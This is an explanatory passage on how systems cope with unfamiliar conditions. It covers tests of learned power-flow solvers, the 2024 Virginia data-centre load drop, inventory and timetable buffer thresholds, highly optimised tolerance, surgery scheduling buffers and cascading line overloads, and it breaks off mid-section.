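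In *Beyond Accuracy*, Liu, Stiasny and colleagues (2026) tested eight neural networks that estimate power flows, changing both grid layout and demand. They made 50 layouts of a 14-node grid, each further from the original than the last. They trained the networks on the original layout, then tested them on the 20 most altered layouts with new patterns of demand. None of the networks' answers met the study's practical standard of feasibility.

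This standard was lenient, allowing the typical error in the power balance at a node to be twice the typical load. But even when the training data included all 50 layouts, fewer than 20% of the networks' answers passed. Five of the eight networks received only the loads as input, so they could not detect that a line had opened. The zero is therefore weak evidence of how much worse a good solver would do under the same changes.

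Arowolo and Cremer (2025), in *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, report better results for a graph neural network that represents buses, generators, loads and lines separately. After training only on intact grids, it produced plans that cost within 3% of the optimum on two of three datasets when one component was missing. On the hardest case, a 118-node grid in the third dataset, the gap was 6.9%. Adding the 100 most expensive outage cases to the training data cut this to 1.4%, although those cases made up less than 0.1% of the available outage data. These figures measure only cost, and Arowolo and Cremer cannot guarantee that the plans respect every limit.

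Applying the model to an entirely new grid is harder. After training on grids of up to 500 nodes, it missed the optimal cost on a 2,000-node grid by 57%. Further training on 5% of the data for that grid reduced the gap to 0.5%. A model trained from scratch on the same small sample had a gap of 1.4%, so the earlier training helped.

In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to improve this kind of transfer. They trained three graph neural networks on grids of 30 to 118 nodes and tested them on a 500-node grid. Training the networks directly to keep power in balance at every node helped two of them. Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines reduced the error by up to 54.6%. Training on three small grids together worked about as well as training on the best one alone, but less well than training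 on the 500-node grid itself.

In all six studies, accuracy under familiar conditions was weak evidence of feasibility under new ones. The results also suggest that varied training data helps mainly with changes similar to those it contains, which fits Bhan and colleagues' warning that most learned solvers need retraining outside their training range. The failures vary in severity, partly because only some models receive the new layout or limits as inputs. All six studies used simulations on test grids of 14 to 2,000 nodes, and none ran a model in a control room, where operators would also face faulty measurements and conditions that no researcher had thought to simulate.

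### Data centres in Virginia, July 2024

On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. Automatic switches tried several times to reconnect the line, and each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage. Backup systems at many data centres count such dips. After three within a minute, they move the site to its own power supply and keep it there until staff reconnect it to the grid. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid almost at once.

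Grid operators usually prepare for the sudden loss of a power station. In this case demand fell suddenly instead, which pushed up frequency and voltage, and operators had to reduce generation and adjust equipment to lower them. The data centres had different owners and sites, but similar protection settings made them respond alike, so this was a common-cause failure. As with the shop that ran down its own stock, the system helped to cause the change in demand, in this case through the grid's automatic response to the first fault.

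A forecasting model trained on hourly demand could not have predicted the event from temperature and time of day. To predict it, a planner would have needed to know how the data centres' equipment was set. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, reviewed the event and in September 2025 issued an alert recommending how grid companies should study, connect and operate very large loads.

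### A test procedure

The operator should hold out whole regimes for testing, such as the hottest summer, every day with a line out of service, or one complete layout of the grid, and train the model on the rest. The test then measures how the model performs in conditions that were missing from its training data. Developers often split their records at random into training and test data. For the city, this would put 2 p.m. on a hot day in the training set and 3 p.m. on the same day in the test set, so the test would mostly measure how well the model fills small gaps. If the operator later adds a held-out regime to the training data, another one has to replace it in the test.

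Records only cover conditions that have already occurred, so the operator also needs constructed cases. Some should have no feasible plan, such as 340 MW of demand with the oil plant cold, because an operator who learns early that no plan will work has time to warn customers. *ML-OPF-Bench* left out infeasible cases, and Rivera and colleagues note that no benchmark yet measures whether a model can recognise when a power-flow problem has no solution.

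The main score should be the share of cases in which the plan respects every limit, followed by the size of the worst breach, because averages can hide large breaches. On one 2,000-node dataset, the model built by Arowolo and Cremer had a cost gap of 0.39% and a very small average power imbalance, but the largest imbalance was about 25,000 times the average. Cases in which the calculation breaks down should count as failures. *ML-OPF-Bench* leaves them out of its AC error and cost figures, so one graph neural network's cost gap of 0.062% on the 300-node grid covers only the 38% of cases that produced a power-flow result.

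In use, every learned plan should pass a check before anyone acts on it. Liu, Stiasny and colleagues propose rejecting answers that violate physical or operating limits and sending them for correction or to a conventional solver. For the city, the rule could be:

- If forecast demand is above anything in the training data, use the conventional solver from the start.
- Otherwise, run a power flow on the learned plan, and accept the plan if it respects every limit.
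- If it does not, try to correct it for a fixed time, then switch to the conventional solver.
- If the solver finds no plan by the deadline, use the fallback that operators have prepared for such a day.

The last step is necessary because conventional solvers fail too. Rivera and colleagues tested a standard power-flow solver on a set of cases that included some close to the grid's physical limits. It solved 66% of cases on the 118-node grid and 43% on the 500-node grid, starting each time from the same default voltages. Starting from the grid's last known state might work better, but only if that state has not changed much.

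The operator also needs enough computing power for a day when every learned plan fails its check and the conventional solver has to replace it. Suppose the learned solver and its check take 11 milliseconds and the conventional solver takes 433, as on the benchmark's 118-node grid. If 2% of plans fail, the average time is about 20 milliseconds. If a heatwave makes them all fail, it is 444 milliseconds, slightly longer than using the conventional solver alone. Failures will tend to cluster because the same unfamiliar conditions affect every case that day, so computing power sized for the average would be insufficient when the operator most needed an answer.

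After launch, the operator has to watch for drift. It can spot unusual inputs at once, but it can detect concept drift only when forecasts turn out wrong. Suppose the city's daily forecast error averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 MW. If the errors are independent, their average over 25 days has a standard deviation of 2 MW, so an average of 6 MW or more is a strong sign of a lasting bias. A lockdown that cut demand by 60 MW would need a faster alarm, such as one triggered by any daily error above 40 MW. Real errors are not independent, because a hot spell lasts several days, so the operator should set both thresholds by testing them on past records.

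Neither alarm would catch the shop's mistake. Once its stock has fallen to 80 units, the shop sells exactly 80 every week and the forecast always matches its sales, although customers want 100 on average. To discover the unmet demand, the retailer would have to record how often the shelves are empty, or stock 120 units in a few shops and see how many they sell.

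## Deciding how much slack to keep

A retailer that has measured its true demand still has to decide how much to stock. If it holds 120 units every week, it never runs out, but half the time it has 40 left over. Standby crews and spare minutes in a timetable involve the same choice, because they use resources every day but help only on some days.

### The newsvendor rule

The standard answer takes its name from a newspaper seller who must buy copies in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. The seller should keep adding copies as long as the next one gains more, on average, than it costs. If F is the chance that demand will not exceed the present stock, one more copy goes unsold with probability F and prevents a shortage with probability 1 − F. The expected gain and loss balance when

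F = shortage cost / (shortage cost + holding cost)

Suppose a factory supplies brake parts to bus companies. It loses $9 of profit on each part it cannot deliver and pays $1 to store each part left over at the end of the week. The rule gives 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so the factory should hold enough to meet demand in 90% of weeks. If weekly demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, it should hold 126 parts.

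Each missing part also keeps a bus off the road, which costs the bus company $90. Including that loss raises the shortage cost to $99 and the fraction to 99%, or 147 parts.

| Stock | Weeks without a shortage | Factory's average weekly cost | Bus companies' average weekly cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 90% | $35 | $85 | $120 |
| 147 | 99% | $47 | $6 | $53 |

Holding 126 parts is the right choice for the factory, since that stock costs it the least. The larger stock would cost the factory an extra $12 a week but save the bus companies $79, so they could pay that extra cost and still gain. A contract that fined the factory $90 for each missing part would also lead it to hold the larger stock.

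Such contracts are harder to write when the loss falls on passengers, or on a firm several links along the chain. Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues point out in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems* (2023) that firms mostly plan for their own operations and those of their direct suppliers and customers. The 99% level is also hard to estimate, because two years of weekly records contain only about one week above it.

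### How delays build up

The newsvendor rule sets one buffer at a time. In a timetable, the delay that one buffer fails to absorb passes to the next task, and Moran and colleagues built a model of how this happens. Each task waits for K earlier tasks and inherits the longest of their delays, minus a buffer, B. It then suffers a new random delay of its own:

delay = max(0, longest incoming delay − B) + new random delay

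Suppose a train has to wait for its crew, who are 4 minutes late, and for a connecting train, which is 1 minute late. With a buffer of 2.5 minutes, the train inherits a delay of 1.5 minutes from its crew. If a door then jams for a minute, the train leaves 2.5 minutes late.

The researchers solved the model for a very large number of tasks, each waiting for K others picked at random. The new delays are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones increasingly rare. If the average new delay counts as 1, there is a critical buffer given by the larger solution of

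B exp(1 − B) = 1/K

Above the critical buffer, delays settle at a stable level. Below it, they grow without limit.

The formula comes from counting chains of tasks. A task's delay can come from any of K possible predecessors, each of which has K possible predecessors of its own, so there are K^t chains of length t. For a long chain, the chance that its new delays average more than B is roughly (B exp(1 − B))^t. The expected number of chains whose delays exceed their buffers is therefore about (K × B exp(1 − B))^t, which shrinks with t if K × B exp(1 − B) is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

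The last column of the table gives the buffer a planner would choose by applying the 90% rule to K tasks that had started on time.

| Tasks each one waits for (K) | Critical buffer | Buffer that absorbs the longest of K new delays 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 3.99 | 3.87 |
| 10 | 4.89 | 4.56 |

The planner's buffer is large enough when a task has one or two predecessors but too small when it has five or ten, because the planner has allowed only for new delays, not for those that earlier tasks pass on. The buffer still looks generous to anyone who examines a single task.

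Below the critical buffer, the average delay grows at each step by the size of the shortfall. With K = 2 and B = 2.5, it grows by about 0.18 per step. If the average new delay is two minutes, a five-minute buffer lets the average delay grow by about 22 seconds per step, or 36 minutes over 100 steps.

A buffer just above the critical value stops delays from growing without limit but still allows long disruptions. In one simulation with 10,000 tasks and K = 7, the critical buffer was about 4.04 and the actual buffer was 4.05. At one point, the average delay rose above the buffer and stayed there for 24,582 steps.

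The formula assumes that every task has the same buffer and the same number of predecessors, and that delays strike independently. A snowstorm that slows every train at once would require a larger buffer. But the model doesn't let operators cancel trains or find other crews, so a real operator might manage with less. In simulations with K = 5 and 10,000 tasks, the threshold was 3.67 instead of the 3.99 given by the formula, which Moran and colleagues attribute to the limited number of tasks. They also expect the behaviour to change if extreme delays are much more common than in an exponential distribution. The model covers only lateness, not overloads that spread from one component to another.

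The paper's data came from a high school and an office, where researchers had recorded contacts between people every 20 seconds, although its abstract describes the threshold as also appearing in real systems "such as production networks". Moran and colleagues used these data because records of trade between firms are often confidential or lack detail, and usually omit inventories. They treated each group in contact as an event, let people carry delays from one event to the next, and added simulated random delays.

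Both datasets had a threshold, but it was lower than in artificial networks of similar size, and the change was more gradual. Just below the threshold, the growth in delays was roughly proportional to the shortfall to the power 5/2. Halving the shortfall therefore cut the growth to about a sixth, compared with a half in the solvable case. This suggests a small shortfall does less harm in an irregular network than the formula predicts, though neither dataset describes a transport system or a supply chain.

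### A threshold for inventories

Stock also buys time, because a factory with a week's parts in store can keep working for a week without deliveries. Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*, model an economy in which each firm makes one product and needs several inputs, none of which can replace another. Each period works as follows:

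- Every firm's productivity changes at random, independently of the others.
- The firm produces as much as its target, its workforce and its scarcest input allow.
- It orders enough of each input to bring its stock up to κ + 1 periods of planned use. A κ of zero is just-in-time supply, with nothing in reserve.
- A supplier that cannot fill all its orders divides what it has in proportion to them.
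- Some of the remaining stock spoils, and each firm adjusts its production target.

In the main simulations, each firm had six suppliers and 10% of stock spoiled each period. The size of the shocks, σ, is the standard deviation of the logarithm of productivity. With κ at 2.6, the critical value of σ was about 0.78. A very large economy keeps running when σ is below this value, but when σ is above it, shortages eventually spread until production at every firm falls practically to zero and never recovers.

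A shock size of 0.78 is large, because a firm one standard deviation below its median productivity produces only 46% as much from the same inputs as it would at the median. The model does not specify how long a period lasts, so it is hard to say how close any real economy comes to this boundary.

On the safe side of the boundary, shortages still make total output fluctuate more than the productivity shocks alone would. This amplification roughly doubles each time the distance to the critical shock size falls by three-quarters.

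Larger inventories raise the critical shock size, but with diminishing returns. For a simplified economy with very perishable goods and many suppliers per firm, Martin and colleagues derive

critical shock size = ln(s) / (2√ln K)

where s is the stock left after spoilage, in periods of use, and K is the number of inputs. With six inputs, a stock of 2 periods gives a critical shock size of 0.26. Doubling that to 0.52 requires a stock of 4 periods, and doubling it again would require 16.

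Too much stock can also make production unstable. When a firm raises its planned use of an input by one unit, it orders κ + 1 extra units, so a large κ turns small changes of plan into big swings in orders. In the main simulations' settings, this instability can arise without any shocks once κ passes a threshold somewhere above 5. If shocks are larger than about 1, no amount of inventory prevents collapse.

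#### Switching suppliers

Martin and colleagues also consider firms that can choose among M suppliers for each input and, in every period, buy from whichever is producing most. When M is small, the critical shock size rises in proportion to √M. When M exceeds the base-2 logarithm of K, the boundary disappears. With ten inputs, that logarithm is about 3.3, so each firm needs at least four possible suppliers per input to remove the boundary.

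Each supplier's productivity is as likely to rise as to fall in a given period, so the chance that it falls for all four suppliers of an input is 1 in 16. With ten inputs, this happens to fewer than one input per period on average. It still happens to at least one of the ten in about 48% of periods, and firms would need some inventory to get through those periods.

Switching also has to be fast enough. In the simplified economy, collapse takes about ten periods if shocks are 10% above the critical size, and about 100 if they are 1% above. A firm that needs six months to approve a new supplier might be too late in a severe crisis but in time for a mild one. Martin and colleagues did not simulate delays in switching. Their calculation also assumes that suppliers' problems are independent, so it does not cover cases such as four suppliers in one locked-down region, which would offer little protection.

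### What protected French firms in early 2020

China closed factories at the end of January 2020, about six weeks before lockdowns began in France's other main trading partners. Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean (2022), in *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains*, used this gap to study how a shortage of inputs affects firms. They followed about 30,000 French firms that imported inputs and exported products, and compared those that had been buying inputs from China with those that had not.

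From February to June, the exposed firms' domestic sales fell by 5.5% and their exports by 5% relative to the other group. The gap in exports peaked at 15% in April and had closed by June. Most of the lost exports came from firms that temporarily stopped serving occasional customers abroad.

Exposed firms with high inventories for their industry exported about as much as unexposed firms, so those with low inventories accounted for the whole average drop in exports. Buying from several countries before the crisis made no measurable difference. Firms that had not diversified seem to have found new suppliers in time. However, the researchers warn that customs data measure diversification poorly. A later summary, *The effects of the shortage of Chinese inputs on French firms* (2024), reports that diversification helped only where firms could find substitutes for standardised Chinese inputs.

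The 2022 study did not find that firms with few alternative suppliers lost more, although Martin and colleagues cite it as evidence for this. Its results fit better with their point about speed, since being able to switch suppliers quickly seems to have mattered more than having several beforehand.

The evidence on inventories is stronger than the models because it comes from real firms, but it has limits. Firms that hold more stock may also have more cash or better managers. The disruption was short, and the same researchers note that French manufacturers' inventories were at historic lows by 2021, after 18 months of crisis. The study measures how stock protects the firm that holds it, so it cannot show whether the whole economy has a threshold. These firms had a private reason to hold stock because they kept their own sales. The gap between private and public interest may therefore often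 be smaller than in the brake-parts example.

### Do calm periods wear buffers away?

*Critical fragility in socio-technical systems* (Moran, Pijpers and colleagues, 2023) argues that a long calm period leads operators to see safeguards as waste. A railway whose trains run well may cut its standby crews. When competition pushes many firms to save this way at once, the whole system moves towards its threshold. The argument follows the economist Hyman Minsky's account of financial crises, in which governments tighten rules after a crash and relax them as memories fade.

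A calm period is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose an operator thinks the yearly chance of a serious disruption is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, so the average is 3%. Even if the true figure is 5%, there is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without one. Ten calm years should therefore lower the operator's average only to about 2.6%, which would rarely justify a large cut in reserves. Records can also understate the value of buffers, because they may omit delays that a spare crew absorbed.

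But neither model includes this drift, so they show what can happen near a threshold but not that operators end up there. The researchers set the buffer themselves in each simulation, and Martin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the cost of holding inventories.

Operators who bear the losses from early problems also have a reason to add slack again. In the inventory model, output becomes more volatile before the economy reaches the boundary, and in the delay model, long disruptions appear while the buffer is still above the critical value. Drift into danger therefore requires operators to react too slowly, misread the signs or pass most of the losses to others.

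*The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (Bouchaud, 2024) describes an epidemic in which people take precautions when infections rise and relax when they fall, so the disease may hover around the point where each patient infects one other person. Buffers might hover near their threshold for the same reason, or stay well above it if operators respond early.

The main evidence for drift is indirect. Moran, Pijpers and colleagues point to Dutch national accounts, in which fluctuations in growth are about as large as growth itself. Thin buffers could explain this, but so could a few very large firms whose troubles do not average out, or outside shocks that economists have failed to identify. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who co-wrote both models and the paper on drift, accepts in *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) that such models are plausible scenarios and that the data contain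 "no smoking gun". A direct test would follow the same operators through calm years and check whether they cut their buffers by more than changes in cost and risk could justify.

### The case for running lean

Lean operation saves money every year, whether or not a crisis comes. Toyota's just-in-time system spread around the world because it cut costs. Smaller inventories need less storage, tie up less capital, and let a firm change its products without first using up or scrapping old parts. Workers can also find defects sooner because they use each part shortly after it arrives.

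Suppose a manufacturer uses $10 million of inputs a month, and holding stock costs 20% of its value a year. Cutting inventories from two months' use to half a month's frees $15 million of capital and saves $3 million a year. If the larger stock would prevent a $20 million loss in a disruption, it pays for itself only when the yearly chance of a disruption is above 15%. Below that, the firm is better off with the smaller stock. If its customers would lose another $80 million, including their losses lowers the break-even chance to 3%. Between 3% and 15%, the decision depends on whether anyone makes the firm count those losses.

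Slack in public services also takes up people's time every day, including days when nothing goes wrong. An extra minute at each of ten stops adds ten minutes to a full journey. If 100,000 passengers a day travel the whole route, they lose almost 17,000 hours a day between them. Passengers can therefore lose more time on a service that is always punctual than on a faster one that is sometimes late.

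Some systems can also run below the critical buffer because they stop at night, unlike a hospital or a power grid. In the example with K = 2 and B = 2.5, delays grow without limit only if the trains never stop. If the average new delay is two minutes, growth of 0.18 per step adds about seven minutes over a day of 20 steps, and the delays clear overnight. Passengers might well prefer that to a slower timetable all day.

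Operators can also keep slack only when they are more likely to need it. Keeping the city's oil plant hot all year would cost $8.76 million, but the operator can leave it cold whenever the chance of a heatwave is below about 1%. This makes the reserve much cheaper but dependent on the weather forecast.

A railway can trim the slack in its timetable in small steps and compare delays at different times of day. If trains are no later in the evening than at noon, with similar traffic, the timetable is probably absorbing its delays. If delays grow hour by hour, the buffers are too small for the number of connections, or the spare minutes are in the wrong places. The comparison should include days of bad weather.

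## Deciding where to put the slack

A railway with a fixed number of spare minutes has to decide which trains get them. Putting most of them where delays are common keeps the average delay low but leaves trains that are rarely late with little protection when something does go wrong.

Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that this trade-off explains why heavily engineered systems cope well with the disturbances their designers expected and badly with others. They call the state such a system reaches highly optimised tolerance.

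### A forest with firebreaks

Their model is a square grid in which each site holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands somewhere and burns the tree it hits, along with every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards. Empty sites produce no timber, but a line of them stops a fire from spreading.

If a forester plants sites at random, the yield peaks at a moderate density. Above that density, the trees join into one huge cluster, and the yield falls towards zero as planting gets denser.

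A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle used a 32-by-32 grid on which sparks were most likely to land near one corner. They added trees one at a time, always on the site that gave the highest expected yield, and reached yields above 0.9. The resulting forest had many firebreaks and small patches near that corner, and large patches where sparks almost never fell.

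This layout does badly if the sparks start landing in different places. When they land evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones. The layout is also sensitive to mistakes, since one tree growing in a firebreak lets a fire spread to the next patch. A random forest has neither problem, but it yields much less. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often "back off from the peak yield", which here means planting fewer trees than the optimum.

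They stress that the model does not realistically represent any particular system. They compare it with real systems only as illustration, for example with a computer network that can lose a router without trouble but is extremely sensitive to bugs in its software.

### Why the losses have a heavy tail

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, turned the idea into a more general problem of dividing limited resources to reduce losses. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, describe it with a list of possible events. Event i has probability p_i and receives protection r_i. More protection means a smaller loss, total protection is fixed, and the designer minimises the expected loss:

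p_1 × loss_1 + p_2 × loss_2 + …

In the simplest case, each loss is proportional to 1/r. This fits a single line of trees, where twice as many cuts make each piece about half as long. Adding protection then reduces the expected loss at a rate proportional to p/r². At the best split, this rate is the same for every event, because otherwise the designer could gain by moving protection from one event to another. Protection is therefore proportional to the square root of probability. An event 100 times rarer gets a tenth of the protection and causes ten times the loss.

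When there are many kinds of event and their sizes are densely spread, the chance of a loss of at least L is roughly proportional to 1/L, so losses ten times larger are only about ten times rarer. This power law has a much heavier tail than a normal distribution, in which the chance of being at least two standard deviations above the mean is 2.3% and the chance of being at least four above is 0.003%.

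On a flat surface the tail is heavier still, with a chance proportional to 1/√L. Manning and colleagues report that the model agrees well with data on wildfires, power cuts and the sizes of web files. This agreement is weak evidence that anyone optimised those systems, because other mechanisms also produce power laws. The prediction also depends on the version of the model. A version that treats the forest as continuous gives a much thinner tail than real forest fires have.

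### A worked case with two events

Suppose 99% of a railway's disruptions are signal faults and 1% are floods. The railway has one unit of protection to divide between the two, and the loss from each event is 1 divided by the protection given to that type of disruption.

The square roots of 0.99 and 0.01 are about 0.995 and 0.1, so the best split gives 0.91 to signal faults and 0.09 to floods. A signal fault then causes a loss of 1.1 and a flood causes a loss of 11, for an expected loss of 1.2 per disruption. With an equal split, the loss is 2 in either event, so the best split reduces the expected loss by 40%.

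If floods become more common and the railway keeps the same split, its expected loss rises. Once the probability of floods exceeds about 9%, the equal split is better. At 20%, the old optimum has an expected loss of 3.1. The optimum for that probability would give a third of the protection to floods and reduce the expected loss to 1.8, so most of the damage comes from keeping an outdated design.

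A railway that puts 9% of its protection into floods does better than an equal split only while floods cause less than 9% of disruptions. The threshold equals floods' share of protection in any split that favours signal faults, so planners can test their estimate by asking whether they are confident that floods will cause a smaller share of disruptions than that. If the railway has 50 disruptions a year, a rise in floods' share of disruptions from 1% to 20% will be obvious within a year or two, but with one disruption a year it could take decades to notice.

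### Designing against large losses

In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) reply that minimising the average loss is a poor aim even if the probabilities are right. They compare this aim with gambling to maximise total return, which leads to certain ruin, whereas accepting a lower return can avoid it.

They gave the forester an objective that penalises large fires more than in proportion to their size. If s is the share of the forest that burns, the forester maximises the average of

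(1 − s)^a / a

With a = 1, this is the same as minimising the average loss. Lower values of a make the forester more averse to large fires. If a is below zero, losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad.

On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the ordinary optimum had a yield of 0.904. The yield fell to 0.900 with a = −3 and to 0.888 with a = −5, but very large fires became much rarer and fires that burn everything disappeared. Newman and colleagues add that the loss of yield could be larger in other models.

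The railway can do something similar by minimising the expected square of the loss. Protection is then proportional to the cube root of probability.

| Aim | Protection (signals, floods) | Loss from a signal fault | Loss from a flood | Expected loss with 1% floods | Expected loss with 20% floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | 0.91, 0.09 | 1.10 | 10.95 | 1.20 | 3.07 |
| Lowest expected squared loss | 0.82, 0.18 | 1.22 | 5.63 | 1.26 | 2.10 |
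| Equal protection | 0.50, 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The second design almost halves the loss from a flood and raises the expected loss by 5%.

This weakens the claim that optimisation must create fragility, because the second design in the table is just as optimised as the first. *Complexity and robustness* (2002), another paper on highly optimised tolerance, describes intricate structure and "robust yet fragile" behaviour as "inevitably intertwined", but the heavy tail appears only if the designer considers one loss of 100 and a hundred losses of 1 equally bad. Newman and colleagues point out that the original theory needs this assumption, and Manning and colleagues accept that an objective which weights large events heavily can cut off the tail.

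With a fixed amount of protection, though, reducing the loss from floods still increases the loss from signal faults, whatever the objective.

Events that nobody listed are harder to protect against. Newman and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a risk-averse forest would also cope better with mistakes and changes in the sparks, because its largest patches are smaller. The railway example supports the conjecture for changed probabilities, since the second design loses 2.10 instead of 3.07 when floods reach 20%. But both designs divide all their protection between signal faults and floods, so neither protects against a cyberattack on the ticketing system, however much the designer dislikes large losses. Robust optimisation also covers only the stated range of inputs.

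Some protection also works against events that weren't on the list. A firebreak stops a fire whatever started it, but it won't stop a beetle that can fly across it.

### Matching spare time to each operation

Hospitals face the same choice when they schedule surgery, because some operations are much more predictable than others. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (Caserta, García Romero and Vaquero, 2026) compares several ways of placing spare time, using records from HLA Moncloa, a private hospital in Madrid.

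Their scheduler reserves the average duration of each operation plus a buffer. If σ is the standard deviation of the duration and α is the accepted chance of an overrun,

buffer = σ × √((1 − α)/α)

Accepting a 10% chance requires a buffer of 3 standard deviations, and accepting 5% requires 4.4. These buffers are large because they rely on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with the given mean and standard deviation. For each operation, the software chooses one of eight values of α from 0.5% to 10%, together with the day, room and start time.

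Caserta and colleagues derive an approximate rule for dividing a fixed amount of spare time between operations. Each operation gets a buffer proportional to σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of its duration. The mathematics matches the railway's squared-loss design, with σ² in place of probability. If a routine operation has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, a complex one has 40, and there are 100 spare minutes, the rule gives them 20 and 80 minutes respectively. The chance that at least one overruns its slot is then at most 26%, compared with at most 40% if each gets 50 minutes.

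#### Results at the hospital

The researchers built ten schedules for periods in late 2018, with 45 to 227 operations each, using only earlier records to estimate durations. They then replayed each schedule with the actual durations. The table gives averages per schedule.

| Method | Days with at least one overrun | Operations starting late | Longest delay (minutes) | Overtime (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
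| Average durations, no buffer | 100% | 7.9 | 631 | 597 |
| Uniform buffer of 30% | 86% | 1.8 | 194 | 598 |
| Uniform buffer of 50% | 73% | 1.3 | 353 | 603 |
| Same α for every operation (best feasible value) | 26% | 0.2 | 25 | 391 |
| α chosen for each operation | 20% | 0.1 | 22 | 347 |

Increasing uniform slack from 30% to 50% reduced the number of late starts but lengthened the longest delay. Caserta and colleagues explain that bigger blocks are harder to fit into the available rooms, so some rooms end up with long chains of operations in which one early overrun delays all the rest.

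Matched buffers also slowed the spread of delays. By the tenth operation in a room, each minute that earlier operations had run over their average durations added 0.73 minutes of delay without buffers and 0.51 with matched buffers. Early in the day, the matched schedules were slightly worse on this measure. Delay also builds up from task to task in a railway timetable with less than its critical buffer.

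Most of the improvement came from using the same α for every operation, which makes buffers proportional to σ. Choosing α separately for each operation added much less.

The table's comparison with uniform buffers is less clear than it looks because the methods had different amounts of total slack. About half of the operations received an α of 3%, which means a buffer of 5.7 standard deviations. If an operation's standard deviation is 20% of its average duration, which is typical in the paper's simulations, that buffer is 114% of the average. The matched schedules may therefore have done better partly because they reserved more time.

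A separate simulation of a 50-operation week included uniform buffers of up to 125%. With the best of these, the Cantelli upper bound on the chance of an overrun on the worst day was 41%. With matched buffers, it was between 18% and 28%, depending on how much the operations differed in variability. But the test scored every schedule by this bound, which only the matched scheduler is designed to lower.

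#### Results under changed conditions

The hospital replay tested the buffers on real operation times, without assuming a distribution, but conditions were close to those in the earlier records. On average, operations took 6% longer than estimated. In the schedule with the worst estimates, they took 20% longer, and matched buffers still did better than no buffers.

Caserta and colleagues also simulated a larger change. They calculated buffers from one set of durations, then gave each operation a 10% chance of taking 25% to 75% longer. With the Cantelli buffers, the share of days with at least one overrun rose from 1.5% to 11.7%. With buffers based on percentiles of past durations, it rose from 7.3% to 25.6%. The wider Cantelli buffers helped, but the simulation covered only one type of schedule with three random draws.

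It did not include uniform buffers, so it cannot show whether matching makes a schedule more fragile when conditions change. There is reason to expect that matching does so for some faults. Suppose an equipment failure adds 40 minutes to whichever operation is under way. In the example with 100 spare minutes, equal buffers of 50 minutes absorb the delay in either operation if it otherwise runs to time. With matched buffers, the routine operation has only 20 spare minutes, so the same failure makes it finish late.

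### Protection against known risks or a general reserve

A designer can also keep some protection in reserve without assigning it to a particular event. A railway can keep a standby crew, and a hospital can leave an operating room free. The choice between a reserve and targeted protection depends first on how well the reserve works against the known risks.

Suppose one unit of general reserve gives the same protection against any single event as e units of targeted protection. With two possible events that never coincide, the designer can take half a unit from each and put one unit into the reserve. Protection against each event falls by 0.5 and rises by e, so both are better protected if e is above 0.5. With ten events, the designer takes only 0.1 from each, so e only has to be above 0.1. A long list of risks therefore favours a general reserve, even if the list is complete, as long as the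 events do not happen together.

For the city, cutting back the trees beside the hydro lines is targeted protection. It is probably cheap and prevents a common fault, but it doesn't help in a heatwave. Keeping the oil plant hot covers a heatwave, a failure of the gas plant or, if the city's plants respond in time, the loss of a line. It cannot cover a gas plant failure during a heatwave, because hydro and oil can supply only 300 MW against a demand of 340 MW. The oil plant also wouldn't help if a software fault sent the wrong orders to every power station.

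Targeted protection can also create new weaknesses. *Degeneracy*, a paper on biological systems, notes that parts added to cope with some conditions can make a system vulnerable to others. The backup systems at the data centres in Virginia, for example, protected each site but disturbed the grid.

Targeted protection is the better choice for frequent events with good records, because the designer can estimate both what it costs and how much loss it prevents. Nobody can calculate the best size of a reserve for events the designer has not listed, but the designer can calculate how much the reserve weakens protection against the listed ones. Suppose the railway puts 10% of its protection into a general reserve that is 40% as effective as targeted protection, and divides the rest between signal faults and floods as well as it can. Its expected loss from those two events rises by 2%, from 1.20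 to 1.22. If the reserve works as well against an unlisted event as it does against the listed ones, the loss from that event is 25. Without the reserve, that loss has no limit in the model.

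## Tracing how a local failure can spread

The value of protecting against a fault depends partly on how far the fault can spread. Losing one power line may go unnoticed, or it may black out a region if the other lines cannot carry its load.

### Three parallel lines

Suppose three identical lines carry power to a region, and each can carry 100 MW. If each carries 60 MW and one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each, which is within their limit. If each carries 70 MW and one fails, the other two carry 105 MW each. Once protective equipment disconnects one of them, the last line would have to carry 210 MW, so it disconnects too and the region loses all its power.

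When one of n identical lines fails, the load on each of the others is multiplied by n/(n − 1). Three 100 MW lines can therefore survive the loss of one only if they carry no more than 200 MW in total. If an optimiser raises the total from 180 to 210 MW, it delivers 17% more power, but losing one line would then overload the other two. This problem doesn't show in normal operation, because every line still has 30 MW to spare. An N-1 check would detect it, but even at 180 MW, losing two lines would bring down the third.

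### Overloads across a network

In a large network, the load from a failed part rarely splits evenly. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, model this by sending one unit of traffic between every pair of nodes along the shortest path. A node's load is the number of paths that run through it, and

capacity = (1 + a) × initial load

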